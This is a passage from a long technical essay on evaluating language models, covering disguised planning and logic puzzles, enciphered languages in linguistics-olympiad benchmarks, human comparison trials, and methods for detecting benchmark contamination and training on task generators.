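Another way to make a problem unfamiliar is to keep its rules and change its words, which is called obfuscation. The best-known example comes from Blocksworld, a standard planning problem in which the solver has to rearrange stacks of blocks. *PlanBench* (2022) includes a disguised version called Mystery Blocksworld. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024) lists the actions of both versions, which correspond as follows:

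| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
| --- | --- |
| Pick up a block | Attack an object |
| Put down a block | Succumb |
| Stack one block on another | Overcome one object from another |
| Unstack one block from another | Feast one object from another |

The facts have new names too. "Object a craves object b" means block a is on block b, and "harmony" means the hand is empty. The prompt explains when each action is possible and what it changes, so a solver that works from the rules needs no other information. A conventional planning program solves both versions equally well.

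*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, September 2024) reports models' results on 600 problems with three to five blocks. Without an example to follow, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems but only 0.8% of the disguised ones. None of the models without special training in reasoning reached 5% on the disguised version, with or without an example. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. It solved 37.3% when the names were random strings, but the prompt format also changed, which may account for part of the drop.

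Valmeekam and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the key for translating the disguised words back. Its accuracy rose only to 10%, although it solved about 35% of the ordinary problems. GPT-4 could have translated the problem, solved it and translated the plan, so the low score suggests that it had trouble combining steps it could do separately.

Those results are now out of date. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini-3-flash, a Google model, solved an average of 97% of the problems in four *PlanBench* sets, including Mystery Blocksworld. Its scores on the four sets varied by only about one percentage point, so it must have solved nearly all the disguised problems. However, the disguise has been public since 2022, and a model may have learned it from papers about the benchmark.

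Newly generated problems are better evidence. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, a study they have since updated with newer models, created 360 problems from eight planning domains. Some were far larger than those in *PlanBench*, with up to 477 blocks. They then replaced every name with a random string. Without tools, the models solved this many:

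| Model | Ordinary names | Random names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

The best conventional planner solved 234 problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer problems when they were disguised, but it used many more reasoning tokens on them, which suggests that ordinary names still reduced the reasoning it needed.

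Obfuscation does not always hide a problem's domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognised a domain from its structure alone, for example identifying the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban when every word had changed. It did this consistently in four domains and never in the other four. Corrêa and colleagues note that earlier training may have helped in the recognised domains, but the scores show little sign of this. With obfuscation, the model solved seven fewer problems in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others.

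Disguised logic puzzles show more plainly what recall looks like. Beyer and Reed (2025), in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, used the "Einstein" and "Zebra" puzzles, in which clues such as "the dog owner drinks coffee" determine who lives in which house. Many websites have solutions to both. Without changing the logic, Beyer and Reed turned the clues into symbols and then filled in new words. In some versions they changed between one and all five of the categories, for example from drinks to hobbies. In another they kept the categories and changed only the items, such as yellow to azure.

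GPT-4o filled in the grid of the original Einstein puzzle almost perfectly, but when all five categories were changed, its accuracy was close to the 20% expected from random placement. It did about as badly when only the items changed. Replacing a yellow house with an azure one doesn't make the puzzle harder to solve by reasoning, so GPT-4o had very probably recalled the published solution. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason, did well with up to two changed categories and worse after that. Each type of change had only three versions per puzzle, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The models date from 2024 and early 2025.

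### Whether people also find altered rules harder

The main objection to altered tasks is that they measure something besides general ability. Like language models, people make mistakes when they add in base 9, where they have to suppress a lifelong habit of carrying at ten, but those mistakes don't show that they can't add. Lampinen and colleagues, in *PNAS Nexus*, gave people and language models logical problems with the same structure but different content. Both were generally more accurate when the content was realistic than when it was arbitrary or contradicted common beliefs.

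Wu and colleagues reply that people may also do worse in a fixed time but can adapt if they have long enough to think and revise. They see worked examples as roughly equivalent to more time, and GPT-4 still did worse in base 9 than in base 10 when given 16 of them. The reply is reasonable, but they had no human results on their own tasks.

Lewis and Mitchell did test people, but their results support the reply only for easy problems. People coped with changed alphabets when the problem was simple. When it had one added complication, such as a reversed sequence, their average fell from 75% to 36%, close to GPT-3's 33%. Symbols made the task considerably harder for them. To claim that a model is less flexible than people, an evaluator therefore needs human scores on the same items, such as those from the trial on disguised language puzzles.

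The evaluator can also test whether habit causes the errors. Someone who slips into base 10 answers 89 to "27 + 62", and a model that falls back on standard Base64 answers Q2F0. The model is failing to suppress a habit if most of its errors are the default answer, while scattered errors point to a different problem.

A second test is to remove the habit. An alphabet of symbols has no familiar order to suppress, and random strings have no misleading meanings. If habit is the main problem, symbols should be easier than shuffled letters, and random strings should be easier than actions called "attack" and "feast". Instead, the GPT models did worst with symbols, and o1-preview did worse with random strings than with misleading verbs. This is only moderate evidence against the objection, because rare symbols may cause difficulties of their own and o1-preview may have seen the misleading verbs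 in training.

Even when habit explains a drop in score, the model may still have a general procedure that is weaker than its default one. A high score on a freshly altered task is good evidence that the model has a procedure that works beyond the default rule. After a low score, the evaluator should try worked examples, a numbered alphabet and more room for written reasoning before concluding that the model lacks one.

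## Disguising a real language

In linguistics olympiads, which are competitions for school students, a typical problem gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations, and contestants must work out the grammar and translate new sentences. The organisers choose rare languages so that nobody has an advantage, and evaluators have borrowed the problems for the same reason. *Linguini* (2024), a benchmark built from the International Linguistics Olympiad, assumes that in most cases a model knows nothing about the language beyond what the problem provides. *UNVEILING* (2025) calls such puzzles a "minimal contamination setting".

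### Why a rare language is not enough

A language that no contestant has met may still be familiar to a model trained on much of the web. In *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning*, Zhang, Aycock and Miyao (2026) gave three models 16 English sentences with translations into an unnamed language and asked which language it was. Over 195 languages, Qwen3.6 named 59% correctly, Gemma 4 66% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna 80%. Giving the models more sentences did not help. The set includes widely spoken languages such as French and Hindi, so the rates for typical olympiad languages are probably lower, but at least one model correctly named all but 24 of the languages.

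The main task was to answer questions about the language's grammar, such as whether numerals come before or after nouns. The correct answers came from Grambank, a database in which linguists have recorded features of 2,467 languages. Zhang and colleagues chose 22 features that a reader could in principle work out from translated sentences, and then varied what the models received:

| What the model received | Gemma 4 | Qwen3.6 |
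| --- | --- | --- |
| The language's name and no sentences | about 75% | about 73% |
| 128 sentences with their translations | 80.7% | 78.8% |
| The same sentences without the English | 80.3% | 79.0% |
| The same sentences with the translations shuffled | 80.1% | 78.7% |

Pairing the sentences with translations of other sentences made almost no difference to the scores. A model that worked out the grammar by matching words to their translations should have done much worse, so the models seem to have used the text mainly to recognise the language, or at least its family or region, and then recalled the grammar. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 82.6% when given only the language's name, and adding the sentences did not improve its score. Always giving the most common answer in Grambank would score 60.5%.

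In their explanations, the models quoted sentences from the text as evidence for 79% to 92% of their answers, and they did so about as often when the translations were shuffled. Gemma 4 once translated "issues" as "niks munia" in Mískito, a language of Central America, although the line it quoted came from a recipe. Qwen3.6 pointed out a mismatch in 33% of its answers, but its accuracy stayed the same.

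Withholding the language's name, as olympiad organisers sometimes do, hides very little from a model, because the model can get the same information from the sentences. When Zhang and colleagues added the name to 128 sentence pairs, Gemma 4's accuracy did not change and Qwen3.6's fell by one point.

This affects how to read the most impressive olympiad result so far. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) gave models the five individual problems of the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad before they were published. The olympiad's jury scored Claude Opus 4.8 at 79.5, when 70.0 was enough for a gold medal. The model would have come fourth among 255 contestants.

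The models already had some knowledge of the five languages. On four-option multiple-choice questions, nine models correctly answered 73% to 94% of those about the languages' background and identified real words from the languages 38% to 75% of the time. Sánchez and colleagues then removed the languages' names and background from the problems for seven models. Most scores fell, but no model's change was statistically significant. The one clear loss was 5.8 points on the Yélî Dnye problem, where the language's name is a clue because "dnye" means "language". The researchers conclude that what the models knew about the languages did not determine whether they could solve the problems.

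That is probably right for these problems, but removing the languages' names is weak evidence for it, since the words themselves remained. The better evidence is that the problems were new and very little text exists in the languages. Web crawls contained less than a megabyte each of Yup'ik and Yélî Dnye. An evaluator who can't commission new problems in such languages has to disguise the text as well as the name.

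### How LingOly-TOO changes the spelling

For *LingOly-TOO*, a benchmark presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025) respelled the languages in 82 UK Linguistics Olympiad problems so that the words no longer looked like anything in the training data. They replaced each language's name with "Language X" and removed clues to where its speakers live. They then wrote rules by hand for which letters could be swapped in each problem, and randomly chose up to six rearrangements for each. The 1,005 original sub-questions yielded 5,990 disguised ones, for a total of 6,995.

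The rules have to be specific to each problem because a careless rearrangement can destroy the solution. Their example is a problem about the Turkish suffix that means "without". Its vowel depends on the last vowel of the word before it:

| Form of the suffix | Used when the last vowel is |
| --- | --- |
| -sız | a, ı |
| -siz | e, i |
| -suz | o, u |
| -süz | ö, ü |

The two vowels in each row have the same lip shape and a similar tongue position, and the suffix takes a vowel of the same kind. Linguists call this vowel harmony. A valid disguise may exchange whole pairs but must not split them. Suppose that e and i become o and u, that o and u become a and ı, that a and ı become ö and ü, and that ö and ü become e and i. The table below compares this with a free shuffle of the eight vowels, leaving the consonants alone to keep the words readable:

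| Turkish | Meaning | Pairs kept together | Vowels shuffled freely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| evsiz | without a house | ovsuz | avsoz |
| tuzsuz | without salt | tızsız | tezsez |
| sütsüz | without milk | sitsiz | sıtsız |
| akılsız | without sense | ökülsüz | ukölsöz |

With the pairs kept together, the original rule still holds word for word. For example, the suffix after "o" or "u" is still -suz. A solver who has seen the suffix after seven of the eight vowels can work out the eighth from its sound. With the free shuffle, the suffix after "a" is -soz, and the sound of "a" gives no reason to expect an "o". The solver would need an example for every vowel, which the problem may not provide.

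Other problems depend on consonants. In Somali, a verb ending that starts with "t" changes to "d" after q, c or x, and "l" followed by "t" becomes "sh". Khouja and colleagues therefore left t, d, dh and sh unchanged, swapped q, c and x only with other throaty consonants, and shuffled most of the others freely. The more structure a solution uses, the fewer disguises are possible. If a problem depends on the pairs p–b, t–d and k–g, the three pairs can be arranged in 3! = 6 ways. If it depends only on whether a consonant is voiced (b, d, g) or voiceless (p, t, k), the evaluator can shuffle each group separately, which gives 3! × 3! = 36 arrangements.

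Some words had to stay recognisable. In a problem on Taa, a language of southern Africa, many contestants got started by noticing that "bòkòsè" looks like "box". Khouja and colleagues kept loanwords that helped with the solution, along with the names of people, gods and sacred places. Two medallists from the international olympiad checked a sample of the disguised problems and confirmed that the same steps still solved them.

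The benchmark scores answers by exact match because near misses often reflect substantive mistakes. In Ulwa, a language of Nicaragua, "iguana" is "kahma" and "your iguana", addressed to several people, is "kahmanama". Claude Opus 4.1 answered "kahmana", which is two letters short but has the wrong ending in the wrong place. Scoring by edit distance would have given it credit mostly for copying a word from the problem.

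### What happened to the scores

The best models scored about 0.59 on the original problems and at most 0.48 on the disguised ones. GPT-5 scored highest, with 0.81 on the easiest level and below 0.31 on the hardest. Reasoning before answering helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.44 with it and 0.30 without. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are less useful now than the comparison between the original and disguised problems.

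Several results suggest that the original scores included some recall. The drop was largest for widely spoken languages. Average scores fell by 57 to 59 points on one problem each in Japanese, Finnish and Italian. Khouja and colleagues used the logarithm of the number of speakers to estimate how much text exists in a language, and found that scores on the two hardest levels fell more for languages with more speakers. They suggest that models guess when they can't solve a hard problem, and guess better in languages that are well represented in their training data. The estimate is crude because some languages with many speakers have little text online, but this would tend to hide the link rather than create it.

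They also removed the examples, which made the problems unsolvable by reasoning. On questions where a lucky guess was unlikely, GPT-4o still got 7% right in the original spelling and 1% in the disguised one. For instance, it correctly translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh without any examples. Llama 3.3 got 2% and 1%. So the disguise almost completely prevented these two models from translating directly.

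A drop could also mean that the models had seen the published problems and their solutions. To check this, Khouja and colleagues obtained five problems from the 2025 competition before they went online:

| Model | Original | Disguised | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
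| o3-mini, high effort | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

All four models did worse on the disguised versions, even though none could have memorized the answers. Leaked solutions therefore don't fully explain the drop, and knowledge of the languages probably accounts for part of it. Five problems are too few to estimate how much.

The evidence on tokens is less clear than the paper suggests. Unusual spellings may break into unhelpful tokens, so Khouja and colleagues tried two ways of forcing a multilingual model, Aya 23, to read the foreign text one letter at a time:

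| How the model received the text | Original | Disguised | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary tokens | 0.087 | 0.050 | 0.037 |
| Dashes between letters | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.006 |
| One token per letter | 0.053 | 0.035 | 0.018 |

They point out that separating the letters did not improve any score and conclude that tokenization alone doesn't explain the drop. But with dashes between the letters, the drop nearly disappeared, because the original problems became almost as hard as the disguised ones. Familiar tokens evidently helped with the originals, either because they are easier to process or because they give access to what the model knows about the words. The scores are too low to tell which explanation is right.

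Khouja and colleagues also report a stricter score, which counts only a model's worst result on each question across the versions. GPT-5 fell to 0.29 on this measure, and they take such results as a sign that its reasoning is brittle. But some of the fall comes from taking the minimum. A model with a 70% chance of answering a single sub-question correctly, whatever the spelling, would get all six disguised versions right only 12% of the time (0.7^6). To separate brittleness from ordinary variation, an evaluator could run the same version six times and take the minimum of those scores too.

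### The trial with people

If a strange spelling makes a problem harder for everyone, part of the models' drop has nothing to do with recall. Khouja and colleagues measured this in a randomised trial with 172 university graduates who spoke only English. Each person had up to 45 minutes to solve one of six easy problems. Half the participants got the original spelling and half got a disguised one. The experimenters changed some words in most of the problems so that participants couldn't find the answers online. In the problem on Kabyle, a Berber language, they replaced the verb "to run" with "to steal", which follows the same pattern.

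Participants scored 21.7% on the original versions and 16.0% on the disguised ones, a difference of 5.7 percentage points. They almost certainly didn't know the languages, so knowledge of them can hardly explain the difference. Knowing English may explain a little of it, since one problem used Latin words such as "populum", which resembles "population". Participants may have found the disguised versions off-putting and given up sooner. They spent somewhat less time on those versions, though that difference could be due to chance.

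The difference in scores is uncertain. A one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.041, but a regression that adjusted for the mix of problems gave 0.059, with a 95% range from roughly zero to 12 points. Only half of the participants did better than random guessing, which would have scored 9.2%. People who can't solve a problem in either spelling can't show a drop, so the drop for capable solvers may be larger than 5.7 points.

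On the same six problems, the models fell from 27.8% to 15.0%, or 12.8 points. Elsewhere in the paper, the drop on these problems is 8.6 points, and reasoning models lost only about as much as people did. The average model therefore lost between 3 and 7 points more than people did, and reasoning models may have lost no more than people. This is much weaker evidence of recall than the drop from 0.59 to 0.48 seems to be. The large drops for Japanese, Finnish and Italian are harder to explain by strange spelling, because they are far outside the range the trial found for people.

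### Removing the alphabet's fingerprint

Khouja and colleagues replaced letters with others from the same language, so disguised Turkish still contains ı and ğ. Zhang and colleagues found that this can reveal the language. Of the Latin-alphabet languages in their set, 87% have a unique combination of accented and special letters. A text with ą, ć, ę and ł, for example, is identifiable as Polish even after its letters are swapped. When they tried a cipher of this kind, Qwen3.6 still named between three and nine languages per run and mentioned the accents in its reasoning.

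Their final cipher separates each letter from its accent and replaces both, with substitutes from a pool that all the languages share. If "a" becomes "e", then "á" might become "è". Vowels still become vowels and consonants still become consonants, so the result looks like a possible language. On the 127 languages to which they applied it, the share that each model could name from 16 pairs fell sharply:

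| Model | Before the cipher | After the cipher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 | 64% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6 | 58% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 80% | 4% |

The few languages that GPT-5.6 Luna still recognised were well-known European ones, such as Italian.

Once the models could not recognise the language, the translations began to matter. With 128 enciphered sentences, shuffling the translations lowered accuracy by 5.3 points for Gemma 4 and 6.1 for Qwen3.6, compared with at most 0.6 points before enciphering. Adding more sentences also helped, which it had not done before. One possible explanation is that the cipher forced the models to work out the grammar.

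Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing English with 14 other languages, including Japanese, Welsh and Swahili. If a model uses the translations to analyse the unknown language, its answers should not depend on the grammar of the language it already knows, but the models' answers did. Japanese puts the verb at the end of the sentence, and with Japanese translations Gemma 4 answered "verb-final" for 74% of the languages that are not verb-final, compared with 15% without translations. Across all the questions, adding translations increased how often the models gave the answer that was true of the known language, by 20 points for Gemma 4 and 14 points for Qwen3.6, but did not make either model more likely to give the answer that was true of the unknown language.

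For example, "three months" in Hausa, a West African language, is "watanni uku", literally "months three". In plain text, Qwen3.6 named the language and gave the correct order. In the enciphered text, it matched the phrase to its translation word by word and answered with the English order.

Copying English raises the score and is easy to mistake for successful analysis, because English and the unknown language had the same answer to 62% of the questions. An evaluator can detect this shortcut by separately scoring the questions on which the two languages differ. Copying English may also affect results on olympiad problems. Khouja and colleagues cite *UNVEILING* for the finding that models have more trouble with languages less similar to English.

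Zhang and colleagues also estimated how much the cipher lowers accuracy when there is little to recall, using 15 languages that none of the models could name even in plain text. On these languages, the cipher lowered Gemma 4's accuracy by 8.1 points, compared with 15.2 on the others, and Qwen3.6's by 7.5 points, compared with 14.5. About half of the drop on the other languages therefore doesn't come from hiding a language the model could name. The enciphered text may have been harder to process because it was about 1.3 times as long in tokens, or the cipher may have hidden clues to the language's family. The estimate is rough because it depends on only 318 questions.

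These were mid-sized models, apart from GPT-5.6 Luna, and they answered with their long reasoning mode off. Turning it on in one enciphered test did not raise their accuracy. On the 24 languages that no model could name, neither Gemma 4 nor Qwen3.6 did better than always giving the most common answer. Given Claude Opus 4.8's olympiad score, the strongest models would probably do better, but that score doesn't show how much they copy from English.

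### Making unseen languages from well-known ones

A disguise can also make a major language look like a new one. In *RASHID*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) enciphered ten well-resourced languages, including French, Hindi, Turkish and Vietnamese, and presented each to the models as a newly discovered language. In Gerestal, their version of French, "Ceci est une phrase d'exemple" ("This is an example sentence") becomes "Qâqi âlz ùsâ nyfélâ h'âjâxnrâ". They applied the same cipher to dictionaries and example translations, which they put in the prompt. Because the cipher is reversible, they could turn a model's Gerestal back into French and score it with existing French tools. Such tools don't exist for a truly rare language, and there is often no expert to judge the answers.

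Given only the enciphered text, GPT-5.1 produced translations unrelated to the original. Dictionaries and examples improved its translations into English, and the improvement must have come from those materials or from its general knowledge of languages. Even with all the materials, only 11.9% of the English translations scored better than the worst possible mark on a measure that counts errors.

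This design fails if the model can undo the cipher, because it can then translate from ordinary French. Bafna and colleagues tested this with 150 texts in five languages. They told GPT-5.1 that each text was enciphered and asked it to guess the language, work out the method, decipher the text and translate it. GPT-5.1's deciphered texts barely resembled the originals. For French, Hindi, Telugu and Turkish, it consistently guessed that the language was English. For Polish it often guessed correctly, presumably because the cipher had kept the Polish letters.

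The test is good evidence about GPT-5.1 under these prompts, but it doesn't show that the cipher is secure. A text contains enough information to determine a substitution cipher once its length reaches roughly

log₂(number of possible tables) / (redundancy per letter).

For plain English letters, shuffling vowels and consonants separately gives 5! × 21! possible substitution tables, or about 72 bits. English has a redundancy of about 3.2 bits per letter, so about 23 letters are enough in principle to identify the right table. Practical methods need more text, but Bafna and colleagues used whole paragraphs. Their disguise worked because the model lacked the skill to break it, and by October 2026 people were breaking historical ciphers with newer models. Evaluators who use this method should repeat the test with each new model and allow it as much reasoning as it will have in the real task.

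Bafna and colleagues acknowledge that their cipher can destroy vowel harmony and the effect of tone. In their Turkish sample, it turns "e" into "o" and "i" into "ö", which splits a pair that Khouja and colleagues deliberately kept together. This may not matter much for a translation test with a dictionary, since the model can look up whole words, but it would ruin a puzzle about the Turkish suffix.

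### Rules for a valid disguise

These experiments suggest five steps for an evaluator who wants to disguise a language:

1. Preserve the structure that the solution uses. Solve the problem first and list every distinction between letters that matters, such as the four vowel pairs in Turkish. Then shuffle only in ways that keep those distinctions. It is worth asking a second person to solve the problem as well, because a disguise may block a route that the evaluator didn't think of. Keeping vowels and consonants apart protects many such routes.

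2. Remove identifying marks. These include the language's name, places and special letters, which should come from a pool shared by several languages. Personal names and loanwords can also identify a language. If a loanword is a necessary clue, the evaluator has to keep it and find out in the next step whether it gives the language away.

3. Test whether a model can still name the language. The prompt should insist on a guess, as Zhang and colleagues did, and the evaluator should also search the written reasoning for names of languages and families. A small test proves little: if a model names none of 30 disguised languages, the true rate could still be about 10%. With none of 127, the limit is about 2.4%.

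4. Measure token growth. Count the tokens in the original and disguised texts with each model's own tokenizer, and report the ratio next to the scores. A large ratio means that some of the drop may come from longer input.

5. Have people solve a sample in both spellings. They should not know the language, but they should be good enough at such puzzles to score well above chance. Scores in the trial by Khouja and colleagues varied by about 20 points between people who had the same problem and spelling. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points, an evaluator would need about 2 × (2.8 × 20 / 5)² ≈ 250 people in each group, almost three times as many as they had. If that is too expensive, a few experts who have never seen the original problems can at least confirm that the disguised ones are solvable.

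## Checking for leaked answers and for training on the task itself

Suppose an evaluator publishes the sentence "We meet at noon by the old bridge" with its rot-13 form, and a model released a year later decodes it correctly. The model's training data may have included that page or a near copy, such as the same sentence encoded with a different shift. Both are contamination, and testing with a new sentence removes the advantage they give. Alternatively, the training data may have lacked this sentence but included many others in rot-13. That practice would still help with new sentences, and it is also how a model would learn to decode.

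| In the training data | What can reveal it | Effect on newly written items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The exact item | Text search, canary strings, prediction tests, a lower score on new items | None |
| A near copy | A search by meaning, sometimes a lower score on new items | None, unless there are enough copies to serve as practice |
| Many items of the same kind | The developer's records, or a lower score when the rule changes | Raises the score |

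### Searching the training data

The usual check is to search the training data for n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens) that also appear in the test items. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open-source models, reports a search of all their training data for 8-grams from 208 benchmarks. The developers removed the matches for the 18 benchmarks on which they report results. At most 0.026% of the documents in any dataset matched, but the developers acknowledge that the search can't find paraphrased or translated items.

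Searching for the original wording can't find enciphered items either. In rot-13, "We meet at noon by the old bridge" becomes "Jr zrrg ng abba ol gur byq oevqtr", which shares no word with the original. An evaluator with access to the data can encode each item in all 25 shifts and search for those versions too. For other substitution ciphers, the evaluator can number each item's letters by first appearance and look for text with the same pattern. "We meet at noon" becomes 1 2 3 2 2 4 5 4 6 7 7 6, and so does its coded form under any substitution table. For Base64, the evaluator needs three search strings per item, one for each position where the item can start in a three-byte block, leaving out the end characters that depend on neighbouring text.

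In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched by meaning for near copies of test items in all the later-stage training data of Olmo 3, an open model, and in 1% of its pretraining data. A program picked out the passages most similar to each test item, and a language model then judged whether learning to solve the passage would be enough to solve the item. They found at least one such duplicate for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of programming-contest questions, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. No single filter they tested, from those developers have published, removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

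The figure for MBPP is less alarming than it looks, because one of its exercises asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of code probably contains several. But the search also found that at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, were in the reinforcement-learning data for Olmo 3 word for word, although Olmo 3's developers had filtered for such copies. They have since corrected this.

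Most evaluators can't search leading models' training data, so they depend on what developers disclose. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) announced that the company had dropped a standard software-repair benchmark because of flawed tests and leaks into training data.

### Canary strings and prediction tests

A canary string is a long random identifier included in a benchmark's files so that model developers can discard any document that contains it. An evaluator can also give a model the first half of the string and ask for the rest, which the model is very unlikely to produce unless it trained on the string. OpenAI reported in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench, a large benchmark with a canary string, had accidentally entered GPT-4's training data. The method fails when someone copies a test item without the string. If the evaluator encodes a test file, the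 canary should stay in plain text, or filters will miss it.

Prediction tests look for signs of memorisation in the model's own probabilities. For a text of *n* tokens, the simplest score is the average log-probability:

score = (1/*n*) × [log P(token 1) + … + log P(token *n*)],

where each probability takes the preceding tokens into account. A variant called Min-K% averages only the least likely tokens, because unfamiliar text usually contains a few surprises and memorised text doesn't. To judge a test, researchers ask how often it gives a higher score to a text from the training data than to one from outside it. Guessing would give 50%.

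*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten detection methods on deliberately contaminated models. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on half the questions from six benchmarks, with worked answers from a stronger model. Its average score was 47.2%, compared with 38.4% after clean training. Several simple prediction tests picked out the text used in training about 73% of the time, and a method that assumes access to similar training data did so 89% of the time.

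Further reinforcement learning on clean questions made every detection method less accurate. It also shrank the benefit of the leak, though the contaminated model still scored 45.6% against 40.5% for the clean one. When Wang and colleagues instead contaminated advanced reasoning models as a last step, most methods did little better than guessing. The models had also become more confident on unseen questions of the same kind, so the leaked questions no longer stood out. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) also found existing methods close to guessing when the leak happens during reinforcement learning itself. The paper's new test, which checks for unusually narrow reasoning, did much better in its simulations.

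A clean result from a prediction test is therefore only weak evidence that a current reasoning model hasn't seen the test items. The test also requires token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. For cipher items, it at least has a fair comparison group, because the evaluator can generate new sentences in the same way as the published ones.

### Freshly written twins

An evaluator without access to the training data can write new questions that match the old ones and compare the scores. Scale AI did this in 2024 for GSM8K, the set of school-level word problems, by having people write about 1,200 new problems of similar difficulty, called GSM1k. Some families of models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little difference. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of the original problems tended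 to have larger gaps, which suggests that memorisation explains part of the gap.

The same year, Apple researchers built *GSM-Symbolic* with less work by turning 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generating 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most models did worse on the new versions, though GPT-4o lost less than one point. Small drops are hard to interpret because a model with 90% accuracy has a standard error of about 3 points on 100 questions, and the new numbers may make the arithmetic harder.

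The Olmo 3 results show a more basic limit of twins. Spiesberger and colleagues trained the model on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems told as stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on that half, and by the same amount on the half the model had not seen. Anyone who used the second half as a fresh twin would have found no gap between the halves and concluded that the score was clean, even though training had raised it by about 20 points.

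The experiment was repeated with four reworded copies of each item per 10,000 training examples, a rate estimated from MBPP. Scores on unseen items were still 10 to 11 points higher than with clean training. Most models probably see a smaller share of reworded test items than this, because with 125 items copied at once, one training example in twenty was a MuSR-style story. The effect also varied by benchmark, and reworded ZebraLogic puzzles did not help at all.

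Spiesberger and colleagues also recommend reporting scores on a related control benchmark, which should improve too if the model has become generally better. Their control for MuSR stayed flat, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it, so that control could hardly have shown a gain. The control for MBPP rose from 55% to 67%, so some of that practice helped beyond MBPP.

### Whether new cipher items resist contamination

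Musawi and Lu give four criteria for a contamination-resistant benchmark: it should test a definite ability, change constantly so that old items become worthless, stay at a stable difficulty and cost almost nothing. New shift-cipher items clearly meet the last criterion, since a few lines of code can produce them.

Keeping the difficulty the same from one edition of the test to the next takes more care. Musawi and Lu argue that nonsense words should be no harder to decode than English because the letter shifts are the same. But QwQ-32B, a reasoning model they tested, repeatedly treated its decoded text as possibly wrong because the words were nonsense, and often ran out of tokens before answering. The prompt can prevent some of this by warning that the message may not be English. The evaluator also has to keep the shift, the length and the number of tokens within the same limits in every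 edition.

Musawi and Lu say that the cipher tests deduction, arithmetic and generalisation, but this is true only if the model works out the replacements. A model with a complete table of letter pairs can decode the text without these abilities, so the only ability the test definitely measures is decoding shift ciphers.

The hardest requirement to meet is that earlier exposure should give no advantage. Musawi and Lu suggest that training on Caesar ciphers may not improve performance, because 50 worked examples in the prompt hardly helped GPT-4o. But they didn't test this by training a model, and Korrapati and colleagues trained a small model that learned the harder Vigenère cipher from generated examples alone. New cipher items rule out recall of the answers, but a developer can still use the program that generates them to train a model.

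### Training on the generator

Ciphers are convenient for training for the same reasons they are convenient for testing. Developers train reasoning models on problems that a program can check, and reinforce the attempts that succeed. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides over 100 generators of such problems, each with adjustable difficulty and a virtually unlimited supply. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) lists "caesar_cipher" among the tasks it selected from Reasoning Gym. Others on the list include base conversion, letter counting, and sorting words and numbers, which closely resemble tasks that evaluators use to tell recall from computation.

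Nobody outside the companies that build the leading models knows which of them trained on this suite or on private ones like it. It seems safest to assume that a current reasoning model has practised every shift. If so, how often a shift appears in web text is a poor guide to how familiar the model is with it, and equal scores on rot-12 and rot-13 may just reflect equal practice.

A score can still be valid after such practice. A model that decodes any new text in any shift can decode shift ciphers, however it learned. *RLVE* (2025), which presents 400 training environments, defends this kind of practice even where a program would do the job better. A sorting program is faster and more reliable than a language model, but a model that practices sorting without one may learn to divide a problem into parts, check its work and go back after a mistake.

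The score is misleading when the evaluator uses it to support a broader claim, such as that the model can follow any procedure it is given. Testing that claim requires a procedure the model is unlikely to have practised, for example Base64 with its bits regrouped. If accuracy stays high on the new procedure, the practice has taught the model something general. If accuracy drops sharply, the skill may be limited to the practised codes, although the new procedure may also be harder.

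Practice also distorts comparisons between models. If one developer trained its model on generated ciphers and another didn't, the gap in scores reflects that choice as well as any difference in general ability. In 2024, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt proposed giving every model the same training on the task before comparing them. This works for models whose weights are public, but an outside evaluator usually can't do it with the leading commercial ones.

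Spiesberger and colleagues raise the objection to their own work that developers may reasonably aim to train models on every common task, which would make shallow skills good enough. That is a fair point for someone who only wants text decoded, but it doesn't help an evaluator predict how a model will handle a task that nobody thought to include in training.

### Problems that nobody had solved

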